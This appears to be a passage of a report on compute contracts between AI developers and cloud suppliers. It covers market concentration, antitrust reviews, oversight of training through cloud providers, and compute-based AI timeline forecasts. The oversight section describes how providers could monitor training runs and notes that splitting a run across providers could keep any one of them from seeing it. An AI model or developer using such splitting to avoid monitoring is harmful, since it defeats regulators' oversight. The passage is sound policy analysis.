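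The developers account for a smaller share of most cloud companies' current revenue. Jefferies estimates that they brought in 6 percent of Amazon's cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 25 percent of Azure's. It expected Amazon's figure to rise to between 12 and 18 percent in the third quarter. Most of Amazon's cloud revenue therefore still comes from other customers, but it's building data centers in the expectation that two customers will bring in a much larger share.

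Jefferies' figure of 45 percent for Google Cloud looks too high if it means payments for computing. Based on Synergy's market-share figures, Google earned about $14 billion from cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, and its sales have grown quickly since. Forty-five percent of $14 billion would be $6.3 billion, more than the roughly $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent on compute from all suppliers in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI has made no known large commitment to Google that would make up the difference. Jefferies was probably also counting what Google's customers pay for Claude.

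Microsoft has tried to reassure investors about its dependence on OpenAI. In January 2026, when OpenAI made up 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog, Hood pointed out that the other 55 percent came from a wide range of customers and had grown 28 percent. But Anthropic was one of those customers and contributed to the growth. Microsoft depends on OpenAI even more for its AI revenue. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, relays an analysis of Microsoft's filings that traces about 70 percent of that revenue to OpenAI.

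Small suppliers are much more exposed. Cape Fear Advisors found that Nscale's largest commitment from a developer was 3,133 times its annual revenue, while Oracle's was 9.9 times. According to Cape Fear, investors can learn little about this from company accounts because the numerical thresholds for disclosing a customer or a deal apply to a single year or transaction. A customer that makes up half of the backlog can still be too small a part of this year's revenue to require disclosure.

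Bargaining power shifts during a contract. The developer is weaker before a site opens, because it needs the capacity and few companies can supply it. Once the supplier has built the site, it needs the developer's rent to repay its lenders. If OpenAI then told Oracle it could not afford its full bill, Oracle might accept a lower rent rather than leave the building empty.

### Whether the deals entrench a few companies

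Critics argue that these deals make it harder for anyone else to develop leading models, partly because of the capital required. At the price Oracle reportedly charges OpenAI, a newcomer would have to commit about $67 billion to rent one gigawatt of equipped capacity for five years. Few lenders would accept that commitment from a company without large revenue or a guarantor such as Nvidia.

The deals also commit supply in advance, so even a newcomer with money has to wait or buy whatever remains. Smaller customers that need chips at short notice presumably face the same high prices Anthropic did in 2026, without Anthropic's revenue to cover them. Microsoft also gives its own products and research priority over these customers.

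Universities and governments work on a much smaller scale. At about $8 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by Nscale's contract, a university laboratory would pay about $374,000 to use 64 GPUs for a month. Isambard-AI, the British government's leading AI supercomputer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The smallest sites Anthropic has considered, at 50 megawatts, would each have more than eight times Isambard-AI's computing power.

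These comparisons show how far behind smaller users are, but not how much of the gap the contracts caused. A shortage would raise prices even if every developer rented month by month. Some of the new capacity also wouldn't exist without the contracts, because suppliers need them to get loans.

There is better evidence against the claim that the deals entrench the largest cloud companies. FastForward's *Microsoft, Google chip away at Amazon’s cloud dominance as neoclouds rise* reports that Synergy's analysts argued in late 2025 that smaller providers were too small to affect the big three's market shares in the short term. A year later, the big three's share had slipped from 63 to 61 percent.

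| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google | $67 billion | $102 billion | 52% |
| Everyone else | $40 billion | $66 billion | 65% |

The 2025 column takes its total and shares from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The big three's share fell by only two percentage points, but it had risen in the two previous years. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives them 67 percent for the second quarter of 2026. That figure probably covers a narrower market, so it shouldn't be read as a sudden fall of six points.

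CoreWeave's cloud revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in the two years to the end of 2025, and the company joined the ten largest cloud providers, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Synergy also lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the providers gaining share, so the developers are starting to compete with their own suppliers.

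More competition among suppliers doesn't necessarily help a new developer. Nscale, Fluidstack and CoreWeave have grown largely by serving the leading developers. Chips from AMD, Google and Amazon give buyers an alternative to Nvidia, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already reserved gigawatts of them. Developers that lease their own buildings and chips need the cloud companies less, but this doesn't give newcomers any more capacity.

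The deals therefore seem to loosen the hyperscalers' hold on OpenAI and Anthropic while making it harder for newcomers to catch up with the two developers. This advantage could disappear if demand is weak. Erkan argues that if OpenAI failed, Anthropic would have to take over all of OpenAI's reserved capacity. By his figures, Anthropic's commitments to the four suppliers would have to rise from about $330 billion to $1.1 trillion, which is hard to imagine. The suppliers would more likely cut their prices, and universities and small developers could then rent chips they couldn't afford before.

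### What competition authorities found

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a staff report published by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2025, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It drew on documents the FTC had ordered the companies to provide. The report found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, rights to some revenue, and rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

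FTC staff warned in a report that partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers could limit other developers' access to computing and skilled workers, make it costly for the partnered developers to switch providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. The staff didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, dissented from part of the report.

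In its filing, Anthropic describes switching as costly and acknowledges that the cloud companies can see its commercial terms, which supports two of the staff's concerns. The concern about exclusivity has weakened because OpenAI now buys from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and several others, and Anthropic has at least eight large suppliers.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same partnerships under merger law. It could investigate further only if a cloud company had gained at least "material influence" over a developer and the deal met certain size thresholds.

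| Partnership | Decision | Why the CMA closed the case |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google hadn't gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but hadn't gained control |

The CMA didn't decide whether the partnerships were good for competition. Its Microsoft decision took account of OpenAI's falling reliance on Microsoft for computing, which shows that compute contracts can affect whether a regulator thinks one company controls another. The Amazon decision would be harder to repeat on the same grounds, because Anthropic would be well above the UK sales threshold if even 1 percent of its current revenue came from British customers.

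The CMA looked at cloud services more broadly in a separate investigation, which ended in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the British market and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year. It recommended considering both companies for "strategic market status", which would allow it to set specific rules for them.

Since these reviews, commercial pressure has changed the partnerships more visibly than regulators have. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in a negotiated restructuring, not under an order from the FTC or the CMA. Anthropic still tells investors that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

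### Overseeing training through cloud providers

Concentration may make supervision easier for governments because there are fewer companies to oversee. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues proposed that cloud providers help enforce rules on advanced AI, much as banks help detect money laundering. A provider would check who its large customers were, protect their models from theft, and record how much computing they used. It would also verify some of what customers told regulators, and could suspend a customer that broke the rules.

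A provider can learn some things about how a customer uses its chips without reading the customer's data. It knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long, so it can calculate the largest training run the customer could have completed on them. Training also produces heavy traffic between chips and sudden swings in power use, which help to distinguish it from running a model for users. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it also consists of running a model.

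The rules would need a threshold that keeps up with the hardware. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and he also asked for rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers training large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, a developer would reach Biden's threshold in less than a day:

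10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP per second) ≈ 62,500 seconds, or about 17 hours

A cloud provider that counted only total computation would have to flag almost every large customer, including companies that only run finished models. To avoid this, it would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

Concentration makes oversight easier, because a regulator could monitor most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's cloud capacity by dealing with about a dozen suppliers. It would still have to combine their records, because a developer could split a training run between Google, Amazon and Microsoft so that no single provider saw all of it.

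The cloud providers also have mixed motives. Oracle would put about half of its backlog at risk if it suspended OpenAI for breaking a rule. Google and Amazon might be more willing to report Anthropic, which competes with their models, but closer checks could show them more of Anthropic's research. A workable scheme would have to limit what providers could learn and penalise those that failed to report.

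Self-owned sites are a more basic weakness because no independent supplier can check the developer's claims. SpaceXAI is both provider and developer when it trains Grok at Colossus 2, as are Google and Meta in their own data centers. Anthropic's equipment leases raise a similar problem. Broadcom knows how many chips it has supplied and the landlord can measure the power, but neither has to run the software, so they may not know what Anthropic is training. These leases make up about 18 percent of Anthropic's total commitments, and Anthropic Direct would move more of its work out of the cloud.

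For those sites, a government would have to inspect the developer or use records from further up the supply chain. Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC could help it count the chips, since so few companies design and make them. The government would still need access to the developer's systems to find out what the developer does with the chips.

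## What the deals imply for AI timelines

Many forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are based on how much compute developers will have each year. These forecasts already assume that developers will keep buying much more compute, so a record contract usually isn't a reason to expect advanced AI sooner.

### From compute to a date

Better algorithms let a developer get the same result with fewer FLOP. Forecasters combine hardware and algorithms in a single measure, effective compute:

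effective compute = physical compute × gain from better algorithms

If a developer uses five times as many FLOP as it did a year earlier, and its algorithms need a third as many to reach the same result, its effective compute has grown 15-fold. Forecasters then have to estimate how much effective compute a particular capability requires, which is the hardest step.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known early attempt to forecast transformative AI from compute in her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She estimated the compute needed to train an economically transformative model by comparing it with the computation in biological processes. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and her highest was all the computation in the evolution of nervous systems, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She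 assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, and her median date for such a model was around 2050.

More recent forecasters usually start from what existing models can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that it completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how the horizon grows with effective compute:

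time horizon ∝ (effective compute)^0.454

On this estimate, 100,000 times as much effective compute would make the horizon about 186 times as long. A model that could do one-hour tasks would then manage tasks that take a person about a month of working hours. The time until that happens is:

years = ln(increase needed) ÷ [ln(yearly growth in physical compute) + ln(yearly gain from algorithms)]

If physical compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, the 100,000-fold increase takes 4.3 years. If compute grows only 2.5-fold, the same increase takes 5.7 years. The table changes one input at a time, starting from the slower case.

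| Input changed | Years to the capability |
|---|---|
| None (compute 2.5×, algorithms 3×, increase needed 100,000×) | 5.7 |
| Physical compute grows 5× a year | 4.3 |
| Physical compute stops growing | 10.5 |
| Algorithms improve 1.5× a year | 8.7 |
| Algorithms improve 10× a year | 3.6 |
| Increase needed is 1,000× | 3.4 |
| Increase needed is 10 million× | 8.0 |

The date depends most on the increase needed, which is uncertain by several factors of ten, each adding 1.1 years. The rate of algorithmic progress has the next largest effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for small models in pre-training, to 10-fold for all methods together. That range moves the date by five years, while the difference between 2.5-fold and 5-fold growth in physical compute moves it by about a year and a half.

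This comparison understates the importance of compute if developers need chips to find better algorithms. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute for experiments, a fall in compute growth from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year also slows algorithmic progress from 3-fold to about 1.9-fold a year. The capability then takes 7.5 years to arrive instead of 5.7. Much of the disagreement about what the deals imply is therefore about how much algorithmic research depends on chips.

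### What forecasters had already assumed

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. Its compute projections come from a supplement by Dean (2025), *Compute Forecast*. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year, limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Together, these would increase the world's AI compute about 2.25-fold a year. He also expected the leading developer's share of that compute to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. By December 2027, it would be using about 10 gigawatts.

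The table compares this path with OpenAI's, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI estimated the 2024 and 2025 figures for OpenAI. The 2027 figure is based on OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts, which Epoch AI takes to mean perhaps 12, and on the assumption that computation per watt improves 1.34-fold a year.

| End of year | *AI 2027*'s leading developer | OpenAI |
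|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 460,000 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.6 million (at 3.4× a year) | 1.7 million |
| 2027 | about 20 million | about 19 million, if it reaches 12 gigawatts |

OpenAI would therefore end 2027 with roughly the compute that *AI 2027* forecast for the leading developer, but only if it carried out its plan in full. A contract that helps OpenAI carry out that plan gives a reader of *AI 2027* no reason to expect advanced AI sooner.

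OpenAI may well miss the plan, since several of its largest sites won't open until 2028. Anthropic's plan to double its power in 2027 implies that its compute will grow 2.5- to 2.9-fold that year, which is also less than 3.4-fold. Revenue has kept up better. Dean expected the leading developer to reach $50 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. OpenAI reached that level by November, when Anthropic had already passed $80 billion.

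The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, maintains a model that predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The group's next update moved the dates slightly earlier still.

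That update uses three methods to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. One extrapolates time horizons and another extrapolates the revenue of the leading developer. The third, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that AI currently makes them twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup:

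log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

This simple version has no term for compute, so it works only if compute keeps growing fast enough to sustain the trend. The group's full model does include compute, and the AI Futures Project told a reader that compute grows more slowly in later years in that model.

The full model's compute figures are out of date, however. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, wrote in the AI Futures Project's later update that the group hadn't revised them since December 2025 and that he had since become more optimistic about capital spending. Anthropic signed most of its large contracts after that date. Those contracts could justify a somewhat earlier forecast from this model, but only to the extent that they exceed the growth it already projected.

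### How to update on a deal

When a developer signs a contract, a forecaster can compare the compute it will have on a given date with what the forecast assumed for that date. If it will have k times as much, and growth afterwards doesn't change, the milestone moves earlier by:

ln(k) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

In a hypothetical forecast, a developer has 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and reaches some milestone during 2028. Its effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, which is 2.5-fold growth in physical compute multiplied by 3-fold algorithmic progress. The developer then announces a deal for 2 gigawatts.

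| What the deal turns out to be | Change in the milestone |
|---|---|
| Part of the 10 gigawatts already assumed | None |
| An extra 2 gigawatts, open by the end of 2027 | 33 days earlier |
| An extra 2 gigawatts with an even chance of opening in time | About 17 days earlier |
| An extra 2 gigawatts that open in 2029 | None |

If more compute also speeds up algorithmic research, the extra 2 gigawatts could bring the milestone forward by as much as 10 weeks. Even that is a small change for a contract that might cost $30 billion a year.

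The TensorWave contract belongs in the first row if a forecaster has already counted OpenAI's deal with AMD. The Ohio lease belongs mostly in the last row for any milestone before 2028.

Delivery dates matter more than signing dates because a developer can't train a model on chips that aren't running. A one-year delay to all the capacity in the forecast would push the milestone back by about five and a half months if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, and by a full year if their progress depended entirely on compute. Forecasters usually expect developers to sign more contracts but may not have allowed for late construction, so news of delays should often change their predicted dates more than news of deals.

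A deal can still inform forecasts before any chips arrive. If lenders agree to fund a much larger site than anyone expected, a forecaster might raise the growth rate they assume for later years. A permanent increase in growth has a much larger effect than a single extra site. In the 100,000-fold example, raising compute growth from 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year brings the capability forward by about six months.

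### The case that slower compute growth delays AI

The first position is that growth in compute drives most AI progress, including progress in algorithms, so slower growth would delay advanced AI considerably. Whitfill and colleagues make the clearest quantitative case for this position.

Their model assumes that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute and that developers improve algorithms only by running experiments on chips. Better algorithms also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Because both compute and time horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, these assumptions imply that the two growth rates are proportional:

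future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

These are continuous rates, so halving growth of 5-fold a year means growth of about 2.2-fold, the square root of 5.

To check the link between compute and horizons, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which uses much the same algorithms at different sizes. If the theoretical model is right, the results should form straight lines with the same slope on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups of results, or 95 percent after a correction for how the developers had balanced model size and training data. The relationship held over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, though it flattened somewhat at the top of that range.

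The researchers then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks, half completed | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% completed | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, half completed | 2 years |
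| One-week tasks, half completed, if returns to compute keep falling | 7 years |

The delays are longest for the hardest milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes much of its conclusion. It assumes that only experiments on chips can improve algorithms, so AI systems that do research can't speed up progress without more chips. The steady trends can't test that assumption, because developers' staff and data grew along with their compute. When human researchers are added to the model, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, but this version still leaves out AI researchers.

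The dates also need updating. The 2029 baseline matches a calculation in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons. That calculation starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 model and assumes that horizons double every 218 days. Models have since improved faster than that. In May 2026, METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

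By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon would take only about 175 times more effective compute. That would take about 1.9 years if effective compute grows 15-fold a year and 2.6 years if it grows 7.5-fold, so the one-month horizon would arrive in 2028 either way. OpenAI has also signed larger contracts since September 2025, which could postpone the slowdown in its compute. The study is therefore better evidence that a slowdown would matter than it is for the 2033 date.

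### Whether AI researchers can make up for missing chips

The opposing position is that AI systems will soon do most AI research themselves, and that enough of this work could keep progress fast even if compute grew slowly. Whether it could depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers' work can replace compute. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of chips eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

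The table shows how much research a developer would get from more labour with the same chips, if labour and compute had equal weight at the start.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the research | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A developer that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per worker as chips become cheaper relative to wages:

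compute per worker ∝ (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

Their basic version gave σ = 2.58, so labour and compute were strong substitutes. In a second version, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so each experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. The estimate then fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

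Neither number is reliable. The study has only 27 observations, and its staff figures include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute. This assumption weakens the second estimate more than the first, because it implies that the number of full-scale experiments a developer could run never changed. The contradictory results mainly show that the answer depends on how large experiments have to be.

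Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that small experiments may reveal little about very large models, but that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. If experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion in AI progress.

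Chan and colleagues, a group that includes senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as independent academics, still consider such an explosion possible. They cite estimates that each 1 percent increase in research effort eventually yields 1.2 to 1.9 percent more progress. If that continued after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else slowed it, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They also calculate that once AI could match top researchers at today's running costs, a single developer's present compute could run the equivalent of millions of them.

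But a developer with enough chips to run AI researchers may still not have enough for their experiments. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the leading developer uses about 6 percent of its compute to run a million very fast AI researchers and 35 percent for experiments. So even in a scenario where AI transforms research, most of the research compute goes to testing ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI labour can replace human labour in research but leaves out shortages of experimental and training compute, so it can't settle the dispute.

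### How close research is to accelerating by itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress could already speed up without any growth in compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress becomes self-sustaining if:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI response to better algorithms > 1

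They put the return to research at 1, because algorithms and research effort have both grown about 3-fold a year. They put the last term at 6.5, meaning that the ECI rises by 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. The condition is then:

extra research effort per ECI point > 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. The ECI had risen 16 points since early 2025, when AI seemed to give engineers little or no benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which was too low for progress to be self-sustaining yet.

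The 9 percent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because an engineer's productivity is only part of research effort. If the true gain was twofold rather than fourfold, the figure is about 4 percent a point. But the 15 percent threshold is equally uncertain. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, and research effort has still grown threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent estimate.

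AI's contribution to research is also growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In an August 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records on general forecasting questions, gave 8 percent.

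Compute deals affect this kind of acceleration through a feedback loop that the 15 percent threshold leaves out. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which developers use to build better models. Anthropic's growth in 2026 followed this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues include the loop in their theory but not in their estimate, partly because a new data center takes longer to put to use than a better algorithm.

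If chips and AI researchers are complements, so that adding researchers helps little without more chips, the contracts will still limit the pace of progress after AI takes over research. If AI researchers can replace chips, the contracts matter mainly before the takeover, because the capacity a developer has at that point determines how many AI researchers it can run. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either case, but full substitution seems unlikely over a large range of compute because even an excellent researcher eventually has to test an idea on a model of realistic size.

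### The case that more compute isn't enough

Some researchers think that scaling current methods won't produce general intelligence at all. The best known of them, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models weren't a viable path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, no increase in effective compute would be enough, so the timeline formula doesn't apply, and developers could fill every site they have reserved without reaching general intelligence.

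The best evidence for this view is that current models are uneven. Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems can answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in a long task. Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers can instead train models on automatically checked tasks in mathematics and coding, but this is harder in fields such as biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments.

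Critics of this view point out that models have kept improving with scale. In 2023, leading systems could complete only tasks lasting seconds, and they now do some AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. A system that excels only at coding and mathematics might also discover the new method that general intelligence requires. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that lets models learn from far less data and keep learning while in use.

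LeCun's argument is therefore weaker against forecasts of an automated coder than against forecasts of general intelligence. Programming has plentiful data and answers that a computer can check, and current methods have improved quickly at it. Whether success at programming would carry over to other work is much less certain, and the size of the compute deals is almost no evidence either way.

### What current forecasts say

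Forecasters give very different dates, partly because they are predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Under the panel's definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel gave a median 80 percent chance that most of its members will agree that AGI exists before 2100, and its dates assume that this happens.

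Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, hosts forecasts for two AI milestones. Its "weakly general AI" has to pass a set of language, exam and video-game tests. Its "first general AI system" also has to control a robot that can assemble a model car.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Assumption about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (first 2026 update) | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Explicit projection, slower in later years |
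| Halstead, AI Futures Project (next 2026 update) | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | The same, last revised in December 2025 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Left to each forecaster |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system | October 2032 | Left to each forecaster |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | Median 2047 | Left to each forecaster |
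| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | Median 2050 | Left to each forecaster |

The AI Futures Project bases its dates on developers going as fast as is technically feasible, without new regulation or pauses like those of 2026. Halstead's own model gave a 70 percent chance by January 2030, but he lowered that figure because the model might be missing something. Kokotajlo also checked his forecast against *AI 2027* and estimates that progress has been about 75 percent as fast as in that scenario, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. At 60 percent of the scenario's speed, it would arrive in early 2028.

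These forecasters have an obvious reason to find their own scenario roughly on track, though they publish their inputs so that others can change them. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may be erring in the other direction, since the institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The compute deals can explain only a little of the disagreement between forecasts. If all of a developer's new capacity opened a year late, the automated coder might arrive 5 to 12 months later, but Metaculus's date for a general AI system and the expert panel's date for AGI are about 18 years apart. Most of that gap must come from different definitions and from different views about whether current methods will generalise, how much AI will speed up research, and how long humans will keep their last advantages over AI.
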